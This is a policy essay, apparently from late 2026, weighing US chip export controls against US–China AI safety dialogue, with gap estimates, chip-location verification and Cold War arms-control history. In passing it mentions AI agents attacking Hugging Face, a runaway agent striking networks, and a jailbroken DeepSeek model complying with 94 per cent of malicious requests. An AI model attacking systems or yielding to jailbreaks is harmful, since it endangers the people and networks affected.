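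The result depends on the difference between 0.6 and 0.9. If both kinds of government would tighten controls with probability 0.9, the calculation after a tightening is 0.45 ÷ 0.90, and China's belief stays at 50 per cent. The new control may still hurt Chinese companies, but it gives China no evidence about whether the safety offer is sincere.

Restraint can lose its value in a similar way. If an insincere government knows that restraint will win trust, it may show restraint for that reason, and Chinese officials will then discount it. They already suspected that the US relaxed controls on the H200 to keep China dependent on American chips.

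### Replies to the Chinese case

American officials have always said the controls have a military purpose. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in November 2022 that the United States was not seeking to decouple from China, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the following April that the controls were not designed to stifle China's modernisation. A Chinese official who accepts that Washington fears Chinese military AI should expect even a sincere United States to tighten controls often. The probability that it would do so rises from 0.6 towards 0.9, and each new control becomes weaker evidence of bad faith.

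A government that wanted to hold China back would give the same reason, so the statements alone prove little. Some outside observers also doubted that the military purpose could explain the size of the controls. One analyst quoted by Kot thought the economic cost of the 2022 rule would be "well out of proportion" to the military concerns.

Trump's own attitude is evidence against the idea that the United States wants guardrails in order to hold China back. After the May summit he told Fox News that it was "a little hard" to put on guardrails while the two countries were competing, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. A president who saw guardrails as a way to slow China would probably have been keener on them, but Trump seems to have feared that they would slow the United States.

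China also benefits from complaining. Li described the Mythos episode as a "critical window of opportunity" for China to show the advantages of its system, and thought it supported the case for the Global AI Governance Initiative. The complaint appeals to developing countries, which have reasons of their own to dislike a technology controlled by a few American companies. It also gives Chinese negotiators an answer when Americans ask what China's laboratories are doing about extreme risks. These benefits don't make the complaint false, but they would give Beijing reason to repeat it even if it privately trusted Washington.

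China also does not need Washington to persuade it that AI is dangerous. In July 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", a remark quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Shortly before the Beijing summit, Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, named two dangers to both countries: cyberattacks carried out with AI and the possibility that small groups will use it to make biological weapons. An American proposal to prevent these could help China even if some of the people who wrote it also wanted to preserve a US lead.

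Julian Gewirtz, who worked on the issue in the Biden administration, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing at first gave AI safety talks "the cold shoulder" and then gradually saw no major downside to having them on the agenda. This suggests that Beijing was wary of American motives or simply had little interest, rather than being eager for help.

### Conviction or bargaining position?

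Chinese officials could believe that US safety proposals are meant to hold China back and also use that complaint to get concessions. It is therefore more useful to ask how much they would change their behaviour if Washington addressed the complaint than whether they are sincere.

The New York talks went ahead despite Yuyuantantian's conditions and ended with an agreement to keep talking, Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. That doesn't necessarily show that the conditions were only bargaining, because China had asked for proof before "substantive" talks and could still say that those had not begun. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuantantian that time was very short, so the delegations had mostly stated their positions and left specific problems for November.

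The October post, which followed a successful meeting, was much friendlier. It dropped the demand to audit American companies and proposed that the two countries begin by agreeing on what counts as a major risk, but it still raised the question of who would write the rules. Because that question remained after the meeting, it is probably closer than the audits to what Beijing cares about.

Scholars such as Xiao and Cai are well informed, but their access to foreign colleagues depends on explaining Chinese positions persuasively without departing from the official line, as yaqil observes of Chinese Track II experts in *Watching the Watchers*. Their articles therefore cannot show whether officials share the suspicion in private. Statements not addressed to Americans are another kind of evidence. In a personal blog post in September, Liu Shengyu, an engineer at DeepSeek, wrote that the best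 AI should be cheap and open to everyone, and "I don't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to do that" (Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). The post is harder to explain as diplomacy, but Liu was writing about companies, and one engineer's distrust does not show what the people around He Lifeng think.

China's responses to the different proposals are better evidence that it is really worried about espionage. It agreed to the incident channel, which reveals very little, without getting any chips in return, and its experts object most to the inspections that would reveal the most. A government that used suspicion only to win concessions would have reason to withhold the channel too, because the Americans wanted it.

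A reciprocal test would provide better evidence of whether China's fear of spying is sincere. Cai names reciprocity as the first principle of cooperation and lists red-teaming among the things the two countries could exchange. The two governments could choose one American model and one Chinese model, agree on the questions, and let a mixed team test both in a third country without seeing the weights. If China refused even that and asked for chips instead, its fear of spying would look like an excuse. Washington would have to show its sincerity too, because Chinese testers would need access to an American model, and Anthropic has blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services since 2025.

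## Do the controls give Washington leverage for safety cooperation?

Some supporters of the controls think the restrictions help the safety talks. Some may believe that a technical lead lets American developers take more care and strengthens the American negotiating position. Others may believe that Washington could relax the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, or that governments could use traceable chips to check whether both countries were keeping an agreement. These aims conflict, because selling China better chips in return for safety commitments would shrink the lead, and keeping American chips out of China leaves fewer there to inspect.

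### Time to be careful

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the policy paper that Chinese state media attacked, argues for an American lead in AI. It says that if American and Chinese laboratories are level, they will feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments will be reluctant to regulate because they fear falling behind. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and action against distillation could "lock in a 12-24 month lead". It cites an estimate that Huawei's chips will supply only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts, and believes they are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead.

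In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) concluded that companies must slow down, partly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and partly because of the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers used it well. But he also argued that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead over Chinese projects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) examines this passage at length.

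Amodei also wants tighter controls because a longer lead would let American companies slow down more without losing it. With an eight-month lead, they could slow by at most eight months before China drew level, the position Anthropic's paper warns against. If the lead were 18 months, they could slow by a year and still be six months ahead. Amodei predicted that his proposed restrictions would widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years", according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

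Chhabra made a harder version of the case when he testified to the Senate for Anthropic in December 2025. He said that China knew it was behind in chips and chipmaking tools, and that the main question was how to keep it there "for as long as possible". He recommended common AI standards with allies and did not mention talks with Beijing. Three months earlier, he had told ChinaTalk that there was almost no chance of stopping China from eventually making its own advanced chips. He wanted the United States to hold the lead for the next few years, when he expected AI to become transformative.

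Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026) points out that the company was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Xiao told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from Chinese open-source models. A slowdown that also held back Chinese competitors would suit the company. But Anthropic has given up some revenue for its position by refusing to serve Chinese-controlled companies, and the argument could still be sound even if the company stands to profit from it.

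### Would Americans use the time?

A lead over China gives American companies more time only if they don't use it to race one another. Amodei accepts this and proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. He says some of this coordination is legally difficult without government help. Without that help, companies might not be more careful even with a two-year lead.

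Trump's remarks are not encouraging, because they suggest he would avoid regulating AI whether he saw the United States as competing with China or leading it. In May he said it was hard to put guardrails on AI while competing with China, which fits Anthropic's argument. In September, however, he played down calls for regulation by pointing to the American lead (ChinaTechNews, 2026).

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, also doubts that a large lead necessarily makes AI safer. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in ChinAI, he cites Armstrong and colleagues' mathematical model of teams racing to build AI. In the model, when each team knows only its own progress, adding another team increases the danger at low levels of capability but reduces it at higher ones. The result is only indirect evidence about the effect of a lead, because it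 concerns the number of competitors and not the distance between them.

Bauschard worries that an overwhelming American lead would make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. There is no public sign of such a plan. Anthropic's paper calls the lead "a powerful deterrent", but it would deter China less if China expected to grow weaker the longer it waited.

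A lead also delays dangerous Chinese models without making them safer. Anthropic's paper cites a CAISI test in which a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. If a chip shortage delayed such a model by a year, defenders could use the time to repair their networks, but the model would still help attackers when it arrived. To change that, Chinese developers would have to train and test their models differently, and the safety dialogue could help them do so.

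### How large is the lead?

Some estimates measure the gap between American and Chinese models in months, and others as a percentage difference in test scores. Epoch AI combines many tests into an index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It also compares the best closed models with the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese.

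Business Today (2026) reported a percentage estimate of the US–China AI gap from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported one from Bloomberg Intelligence. The state newspaper China Daily gave a more recent percentage in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The newest estimate, in Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), is a forecast in months.

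| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by country | Since 2023 | Time Chinese models take to match American ones on the index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, by openness | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the index | 4 months on average |
| Stanford, in Business Today | March 2026 | Performance of the best models | 2.7 per cent |
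| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading American models | About 8 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | Model performance | 6 per cent, down from 9 in May |
| China Daily | October 2026 | Performance of top models | About 3 per cent |
| Ahmed | November 2026 | Possible future lag of Chinese models | Up to 9 months |

The percentages do not form a single series. China Daily called 3 per cent the lowest gap on record seven months after Stanford reported 2.7 per cent, so the two must have measured different things. A small percentage gap can also mean a large difference in error rates. A model that answers 94 per cent of questions correctly makes twice as many mistakes as one that answers 97 per cent correctly.

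*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that estimates of China's lag in months depend on which models the researcher compares. Suppose American models scored 148 in January and 153 in April, and a Chinese model scored 150 in October. The lag is nine months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model has passed, and six months if measured from the April model, which it has not yet matched. It is nearly eight months if measured from early February, when a straight line between the two American scores would reach 150.

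The choice of tests also matters. Some of CAISI's tests are hidden from outsiders, which stops developers from training their models to pass them. But a commenter in an online discussion, *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind*, noted that a less charitable reader would say American models did best on tests only the US government could run. Public rankings are also flawed because they leave out models that companies keep private, as Anthropic did with Mythos in the spring.

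A reasonable estimate of the gap in spring 2026 is seven or eight months. The scores suggest that it then narrowed until early autumn. The new controls and defences against distillation may now be widening it again. Of these figures, only the largest gap in Epoch's record falls within the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants.

### Did a smaller lead bring Washington to the table?

Washington became more willing to talk as its lead shrank. According to Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026. For much of that year the Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety talks. It agreed to a dialogue in May, when the gap was 9 per cent. The first round took place in September, less than three weeks before China Daily reported a gap of 3 per cent.

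The connection also has a plausible explanation. American officials were alarmed by Mythos partly because they expected Chinese developers to match it within a year. If they had expected a two-year lead, they would have expected more time to repair vulnerable systems and seen less need for Beijing's help. This counts against Anthropic's view that the prospects for talks are best when the American lead is large.

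The evidence is far from conclusive. Mythos was an American advance that might have frightened officials whatever the size of the gap. Trump also wanted stable relations for the sake of trade. Anthropic's paper argues that a lead would help democracies get favourable terms, which is different from securing talks, and the agreements of 2026 demanded too little of either country to test that claim. The Chinese delegates at Geneva were not eager to discuss extreme risks even though China was behind.

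A smaller lead can also make Washington more determined to restrict China. Chow (2026) wrote in July, in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, that China's advances had put American AI policy at a crossroads. Washington then both opened the dialogue in September and extended the controls in November.

### Trading chips for promises

Controls are useful in a bargain only if Washington is prepared to give some of them up. There is no public record of any administration offering to relax a control in return for an AI safety commitment. Trump's officials bargained over controls in 2025, but in exchange for minerals, and they allowed sales of H200 chips without any published safety commitment.

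The most committed supporters of the controls do not want to trade them for safety cooperation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) praised the incident channel and called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". Chhabra told the Senate that China wanted to trap the United States into trading its most advanced technology for licences to buy minerals.

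These supporters can defend the controls without claiming that they help diplomacy. McGuire, a former Biden official, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates* that in 2021 and 2022 the administration theorized that the "scaling laws" would hold, meaning that more computing power would keep producing better AI. If the theory is right, denying China chips limits what its military and intelligence services can do, even if Beijing never agrees to anything.

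Anthropic's position is harder to defend because it makes the larger claim that a lead would give Washington "significant leverage" to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. If Washington never relaxes the controls, it will have to offer something else or threaten something worse, and the paper does not say which.

Congress would not have to approve a limited exchange. The controls are BIS regulations, and Trump allowed sales of the H20 and the H200 without a vote. But Congress can change the law. Two days after Chhabra's testimony, the subcommittee's chairman, Pete Ricketts, and its senior Democrat, Chris Coons, introduced a bill to bar the Commerce Department from licensing chips better than those China could already buy for 30 months. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved another bill, which would let Congress block chip sales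 to China much as it can block arms sales. The H200 sales went ahead anyway. Chinese negotiators would still have to consider whether a new law or the next president might reverse any U.S. concession they had traded for.

The exchange would be hard to design. Suppose Washington offered 100,000 advanced chips if China's main developers tested every new model for its ability to conduct cyberattacks. The United States could not take the chips back once they arrived, but a developer could quietly stop testing or do it badly. Washington could reduce the risk by releasing 10,000 chips a quarter while the tests continued, but it would still need to know whether the developers were testing honestly. The minerals deal was easier to monitor because American buyers could count the shipments.

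Beijing might also ask for too much in return for safety cooperation. It turned away most of the H200s, so it would probably ask for the technology that people who value the American lead are least willing to sell.

### Leverage from dependence

Those who would loosen the controls argue that selling chips to China would give Washington leverage, because a country that depends on American chips has something to lose if they are cut off. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States should sell China enough chips for Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Nvidia has a financial interest in this view, since it would sell the chips.

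In the ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra challenged supporters of this idea to name an industry where it had worked. He described a pattern in which China buys a product until it can make its own, then pushes out the American supplier and competes for the world market. Beijing's handling of the H200 suggests he is right that China is reluctant to become dependent.

Ding argues, however, that the controls may speed up China's development of its own advanced chips and encourage suppliers to reorganise in ways that protect them from later controls. If he and Chhabra are both right, the United States will lose leverage over time whether it sells the chips or withholds them.

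Much of the disagreement between Chhabra and Ding is about timing. In September 2025, Chhabra expected transformative AI within about three years. If that is right, a strategy that works until 2028 may be enough, even if China makes excellent chips in 2035. Ding found that earlier technologies, such as electricity, took decades to change economies and armies. If AI takes ten years or more to alter the balance of power, Washington will have used its controls early and given China time to escape them. Developments in 2026 support Chhabra's view of how fast models improve, but provide less evidence about how quickly armies and industries can put the models to use.

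### Using chips to check an agreement

*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a Cairo Review article critical of the controls, traces them partly to "compute governance", the idea that governments can govern AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Many proposals for verifying compliance with an international agreement start from the same idea.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs. Members would track AI chips and check how their owners used them. MIRI wants to halt the development of superintelligence everywhere, so it is less interested than Anthropic in who is ahead. IFP, the Washington think tank that forecast China's use of rented chips, recommends the smaller step of using the US government's dialogue with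 China to prepare verification measures.

Anthropic, too, wrote in a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations that a meaningful slowdown would require laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others had stopped.

Counting chips helps because the computation in a training run is roughly the number of chips multiplied by their working speed and the time they run. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, 10,000 chips perform about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds. A developer hiding only 1,000 chips would need ten months to do the same. Inspectors who know where nearly all the large groups of chips are can therefore limit how much anyone trains in secret, even without seeing the models.

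Export controls could help inspectors build such a register. BIS can make reporting a condition of a licence. Few companies make advanced chips, so their sales records would show inspectors where to start looking.

### How a location check works

A location check tests roughly where a chip is without anyone having to visit it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server times the reply. The signature shows that this particular chip answered. Since signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

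Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Singapore. If a server there gets an answer from a chip in 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. The owner could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but could make it seem closer only by copying the chip's key into another device.

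The check shows where a chip is, but not who is renting it or what it is calculating. A Chinese company using rented chips in Singapore would pass. To verify a limit on training, inspectors would also need records of what the chips had computed and a way to find chips that never respond to the check, including those Huawei makes without the location feature.

### The H20 and the alleged backdoors

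American politicians promoted location checks as a way to enforce export controls. In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill to require them on exported advanced chips. On 23 July the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring the same technology to keep such chips out of countries of concern. The administration had just agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip to China again.

On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways to reach or control the chip from outside) in the H20. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

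Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and its security chief wrote the following week that they should never have them. The regulator published no technical evidence and may also have wanted a reason to discourage purchases. But the suspicion was not absurd. Two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing advanced chips, to catch buyers who diverted them to China. The devices were in the shipments, not the chips, and the report does not support the claim about the H20, but it does show that Washington was willing to track hardware without telling the buyer.

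The dispute damaged a tool that both countries might later have needed. A timing check is harmless in itself and need not include a way to turn the chip off. But Chinese officials first encountered it as an American requirement for American chips, intended to help the agency that restricts China's supply. To be sure that the chip did nothing else, Chinese engineers would have to examine its design and control software, which Nvidia would be reluctant to show them.

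Suppose a data centre in Guangzhou accepts location checks under a safety agreement, and the checks show that 500 of its 20,000 chips have moved. The safety inspectors want to know whether somebody is assembling a secret cluster, while the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wants to know whether the chips have gone to the army and whether to stop the next shipment. If BIS acts on the information, other Chinese operators will have good reason to refuse the checks or buy Huawei chips instead. The inspectors would then see less of China's computing power than before.

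Tighter controls add to this problem even if nobody misuses the information. A company that has smuggled chips into China is very unlikely to register them. Chinese developers that rent computing power in Japan or Malaysia use data centres that a third country could inspect. If the November rule pushes their work back into China, inspectors will need Beijing's permission to see it. However, the rule also makes foreign data centres investigate their customers, and those records could help inspectors allowed to use them.

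Discussing Anthropic's proposals, Ding similarly argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if checks built into chips turn out to be useful for governing AI. He accepts that the benefits of the controls might still outweigh this harm.

A check that both governments could trust would probably have to be separate from the export controls. American and Chinese engineers could design it together, install it in data centres in both countries, and send the results to a body that has no say over export licences. They could attach it to a building's network or power supply so that it also covered Huawei's chips. It would reveal a good deal about both American and Chinese laboratories. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that their proposed agreement could leak sensitive information and would give up the American technological lead.

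## Can a security establishment compete and cooperate with the same rival at once?

The United States withheld technology from the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War and still signed arms agreements with it, including one when the controls were especially strict. So a security establishment can compete and cooperate with the same rival at once, at least on nuclear weapons. AI is harder because the chips Washington withholds from China are used to make the technology the two governments want to discuss.

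### What enemies have in common

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin wrote that America's military relation with potential enemies is "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control*, 2009). They argued that both sides want to avoid a war neither intends, reduce the costs and risks of the arms race, and limit the violence if war comes anyway. Their view departed from that of most Americans in the 1950s, who thought of military strength and disarmament as opposites.

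Their main example was surprise attack. Suppose each of two countries could destroy most of the other's missiles by firing first. Neither wants a war, but each knows the other would gain by striking first if war seemed likely, so in a crisis each has a reason to strike before the other does. If both hide their missiles or put them in hardened silos, neither loses much by waiting, and the danger falls. So a country can be safer when its enemy's weapons are harder to destroy.

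The same reasoning applies to AI accidents, since a runaway Chinese agent could attack American networks without anyone in Beijing having ordered it.

In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Jervis explains that the theory works best if wars start because frightened states misread each other. If wars start because an aggressive state sees weakness, a government may be wiser to keep its rival vulnerable, and good military policy will often conflict with arms control. Even then, some common interest remains. Jervis points out that the enemies in the Second World War refrained from using poison gas even while trying to destroy each other's governments.

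### Linkage and its first test

Two weeks after becoming president, Richard Nixon wrote to his defence secretary that confrontation in one place and real cooperation in another "cannot long be sustained simultaneously" (*Letter From President Nixon to Secretary of Defense Laird*, 1969). The previous administration had instead tried to insulate agreements with the Soviet Union from conflicts elsewhere. Nixon thought this might be sound for cultural or scientific exchanges, but he wanted arms talks to advance alongside political questions such as the Middle East and Vietnam.

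Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, explained the reasoning to reporters two days later. He said that few of the incidents that had brought war closer since 1949 came from the balance of weapons, and many came from political disputes. He added that arms talks that went ahead regardless of those disputes could become a "safety valve" that made the disputes safer to continue. China could now make a similar complaint about Washington, since Chhabra has described diplomacy as a way to limit the blowback from new controls.

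Linkage was looser in practice than it sounded. Nixon told congressional leaders that month that progress on politics was not "a condition" of progress on arms. But the American diplomat Malcolm Toon thought the Soviets were "uneasy as to the real meaning of linkage", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on a meeting with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. A government may want that uncertainty as leverage, but the uncertainty also makes it harder for the other side to know what would satisfy that government.

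The test came in March 1972, when North Vietnam launched an offensive with Soviet weapons two months before Nixon was due in Moscow. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969-1976, Volume I*, records that Nixon and Kissinger decided to threaten to abort the summit unless Moscow restrained its ally. Three weeks before the summit, the United States bombed North Vietnam and mined its harbours. Kissinger recalled in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations* that these actions threatened everything his private channel with Dobrynin was meant to achieve. But neither government cancelled the summit, and in May they signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons.

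Both had warned that the issues were linked, but kept them separate when it mattered. Nixon's recent visit to China, the Soviet Union's rival, gave Soviet leaders another reason to receive him. According to Kissinger, Dobrynin had become noticeably keener on a summit as soon as Nixon announced that trip.

### Sullivan's managed competition

Jake Sullivan ran Biden's National Security Council while it imposed the chip controls and opened the Geneva talks. In the summer of 2025, he told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the policy was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition closely enough to keep it from turning into conflict. He called talks on shared AI risks "a modern version of arms control".

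Sullivan's position resembles Schelling and Halperin's more than Nixon's. He calls the rivalry a "chronic condition" and does not expect a final settlement or want to wait for one. He is sceptical of a grand bargain because the two countries would go on competing after signing it.

The host, Nathan Labenz, objected that if each country suspects the other of seeking dominance through AI, they are in an arms race, and neither can check a data centre the way satellites can find missile silos. Sullivan admitted his answer would sound "a little evasive". He preferred to leave the question of dominance open until both governments understood the technology better, and to maintain lines of communication in the meantime.

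A warning channel may work even if neither government says how the competition should end. That ambiguity is less useful for an agreement to limit AI development, because each government would need to know whether the other meant to use the pause to get ahead. Sullivan also said his administration had shown that managed competition could work. The record on AI supports him only in part, since after the Geneva talks the two governments made the Lima statement on nuclear weapons but held no second round of the AI dialogue.

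### When does it pay to walk out?

A simple calculation shows why a government might attend talks with a rival whose policies it resents. Let V be the value of the talks to that government, C the value of the concession it wants, and p the chance that walking out wins the concession. If the government stays, it gets V. If it walks out, it loses V and gets C with probability p, which is worth pC on average. Walking out pays if

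pC > V, or p > V ÷ C.

With V = 10 and C = 50, the chance of success must exceed 20 per cent.

This assumes that a walkout ends the talks for good. If winning the concession would also bring the talks back, a successful walkout is worth C + V, and the threshold falls to 10 ÷ 60, or about 17 per cent.

American officials said before the Geneva talks that the controls were not up for negotiation. If the Chinese delegation thought walking out had a 2 per cent chance of changing that, a walkout had an expected value of only 1. China would have done better to attend even if it valued the talks at just 2.

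Protesting during the meeting does little harm and might do some good. Suppose a protest has a 1 per cent chance of winning the concession, which adds 0.5 to the expected value of attending, and causes annoyance that subtracts 0.2. Attending and protesting is then worth 10.3, compared with 10 for attending in silence and 1 for walking out. China can attend and protest even if it objects strongly to the controls, because its choice depends on what a walkout would achieve.

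Suspending talks would get Beijing relief from an export control only if Washington valued the talks more than the control, and there is little sign that it does. Chinese mineral restrictions hurt American factories directly, and in 2025 they led Washington to suspend the Affiliates Rule. Because Beijing has this better way to apply pressure, it has less reason to give up a useful channel.

The model also suggests that hinting at a concession can be risky. When Biden said in May 2023 that lifting the sanctions on Li Shangfu was under discussion, he gave Beijing a reason to hold out for their removal. Offering chips for safety commitments could have the same effect on the AI dialogue. China might delay a round of talks in the hope of a better offer, but it would have little to gain by staying away if the United States firmly refused to make such a trade.

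The other two values can also change. Chow's former officials thought the dialogue was valuable because Washington learned about Chinese AI from it, and China can learn about American AI in the same way. Having the Treasury lead the AI talks, alongside trade, raises their value further. If the same meetings also offered China tariff relief worth 20, V would rise to 30 and a walkout would need a 60 per cent chance of success.

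Sullivan thinks Chinese leaders largely believe their own claim that the controls are futile because China will make its own chips. If he is right, C is smaller. If relief from the controls were worth only 20 to them and the talks were still worth 10, the threshold would be 50 per cent. Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s gives his view some support, though Beijing might value chipmaking machines much more than those chips.

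### What the calculation leaves out

In the model, each decision is a single event, but governments also care about their reputations. With p at 10 per cent, walking out of the talks in the first example is worth 5 and staying is worth 10. Walking out would still be the better choice if it made Washington hesitate over later measures and that hesitation was worth more than 5. This probably explains why China has closed military channels in disputes over Taiwan. Beijing could not undo Nancy Pelosi's visit, but it could make other American politicians more reluctant to go.

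Domestic politics can also change the choice. Suppose attending the talks is worth 10 to Chinese leaders, but attending quietly after a new restriction makes them look weak at home, which lowers that value by 12. Quiet attendance is then worth −2, and they would rather stay away. If a public protest reduces the loss to 3, attending is worth about 7. An American who hears the protest only as an attack on the talks may miss that it allows the Chinese delegation to attend.

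A government can also attend talks but hold back, giving up part of their value to keep some pressure on its rival. Parts of the same government can disagree about whether to talk at all. China's foreign ministry may value a dialogue that its security services regard as a way for Americans to collect intelligence, so the outcome depends partly on which of them Xi listens to.

### CoCom and the arms treaties

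From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their restrictions on selling technology to the Communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, part of a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes CoCom as an informal body in Paris with no treaty and no power to enforce its decisions. Its members kept secret lists of military, nuclear and industrial goods. To sell an item on the embargo list, a company needed an exception approved by every member.

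Western export controls during the Cold War had much the same purpose as the chip controls. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) explains that Western governments did not expect to match the Soviet bloc's numbers of soldiers and tanks, so they relied on better weapons. To protect that advantage, they also had to control civilian goods with military uses.

| Date | Technology controls | Arms control |
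|---|---|---|
| May 1972 | CoCom in force, with more exceptions than before | First agreement on strategic weapons |
| January 1980 | Carter halts licences for high technology | Carter asks the Senate to delay the SALT II treaty |
| September 1987 | Japan and Norway tighten their laws after the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair | Agreement on risk reduction centres; agreement in principle on medium-range missiles |
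| December 1987 | American veto on exceptions for the most advanced goods | Signing of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty |

The 1972 agreement is the weaker evidence that denial and cooperation can coexist, because the controls were loosening at the time. Marks (2023) attributes the loosening to Nixon's pursuit of détente with Moscow. CoCom's embargo list still had 151 items in September 1972, but the value of the exceptions CoCom approved had risen from $11 million in 1967 to $124 million in 1972. American companies accounted for about half the exceptions between 1971 and 1975, partly because they led the world in computers.

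In January 1980, the United States restricted trade with the Soviet Union and delayed arms control at the same time. After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, Carter said in *Address by President Carter to the Nation* that the United States could not "continue to do business as usual". He stopped licensing high-technology exports to the Soviet Union, withheld 17 million tons of grain and asked the Senate to put off considering SALT II, a treaty limiting strategic weapons that he had called a major goal. An internal memorandum by his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, shows an attempt to preserve the treaty by keeping it on the Senate calendar and continuing to say that it mattered whatever the tone of relations, but the Senate never voted on it.

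SALT II went unratified because of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, not because of a new export control. The invasion led Carter to tighten export controls and also left him without the political support he needed to ratify the treaty. Nixon's warning about confrontation and cooperation fits this case better than it fits 1972. RSIS made a similar point about AI a week after the Geneva talks, warning that neither government could completely separate the dialogue from the rest of the relationship.

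The controls remained tight afterwards. In the early 1980s Washington told its allies that it would veto every exception for the most advanced goods going to the Soviet Union. That policy was still in place at the end of the decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sanctions Against the Soviets May Be the Hottest Potato on Bush’s Plate*. The Soviets walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles in November 1983 because new American missiles were arriving in West Germany, rather than over the controls. They failed to stop the missiles and returned to arms talks in 1985.

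### One day in September 1987

The Toshiba–Kongsberg affair shows how little a fight over technology can disturb negotiators who want an agreement. In the early 1980s, a Soviet trading organisation with links to the KGB obtained advanced Western milling machines that could cut smoother submarine propellers, which make a submarine quieter and harder to find. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, the Soviets bought four machines in April 1981 for $17.4 million. Toshiba Machine of Japan made them, and the Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied electronic controllers.

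When the sales became public, Congress wanted to punish the companies. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban Toshiba's imports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Enlists Unlikely Allies in Battle* (1987). On 18 September the White House opposed mandatory sanctions and asked allies to strengthen their own laws. In its statement, published by the Reagan Library (1987), it still called the sales a "graphic" example of damage to Western security.

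The same day, the United States and the Soviet Union announced an agreement in principle to eliminate their medium-range missiles. Their joint statement (Reagan Library, 1987) covers regional conflicts, human rights and nuclear testing, but does not mention export controls or Toshiba. The two countries were also in dispute over an American soldier shot by Soviet troops in Germany. When reporters asked Ronald Reagan about the shooting, he said that his secretary of state had already protested, according to a transcript (Reagan Library, 1987). The Americans had protested and kept negotiating, as China did at Geneva.

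The controls did not prevent the INF Treaty, but the dates don't show whether they made agreement slower or harder to reach. Jervis attributes the progress of those years mainly to changes inside the Soviet Union under Mikhail Gorbachev. An AI agreement might therefore depend more on whether both leaders want one than on whether chip controls are relaxed.

### Chips are closer to the subject of the talks

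The INF Treaty covered missiles that the United States and the Soviet Union already had. The Soviets could count and destroy theirs without Western computers or machine tools. They could agree to the treaty and keep objecting to CoCom's export controls, because the treaty did not affect what technology they could buy.

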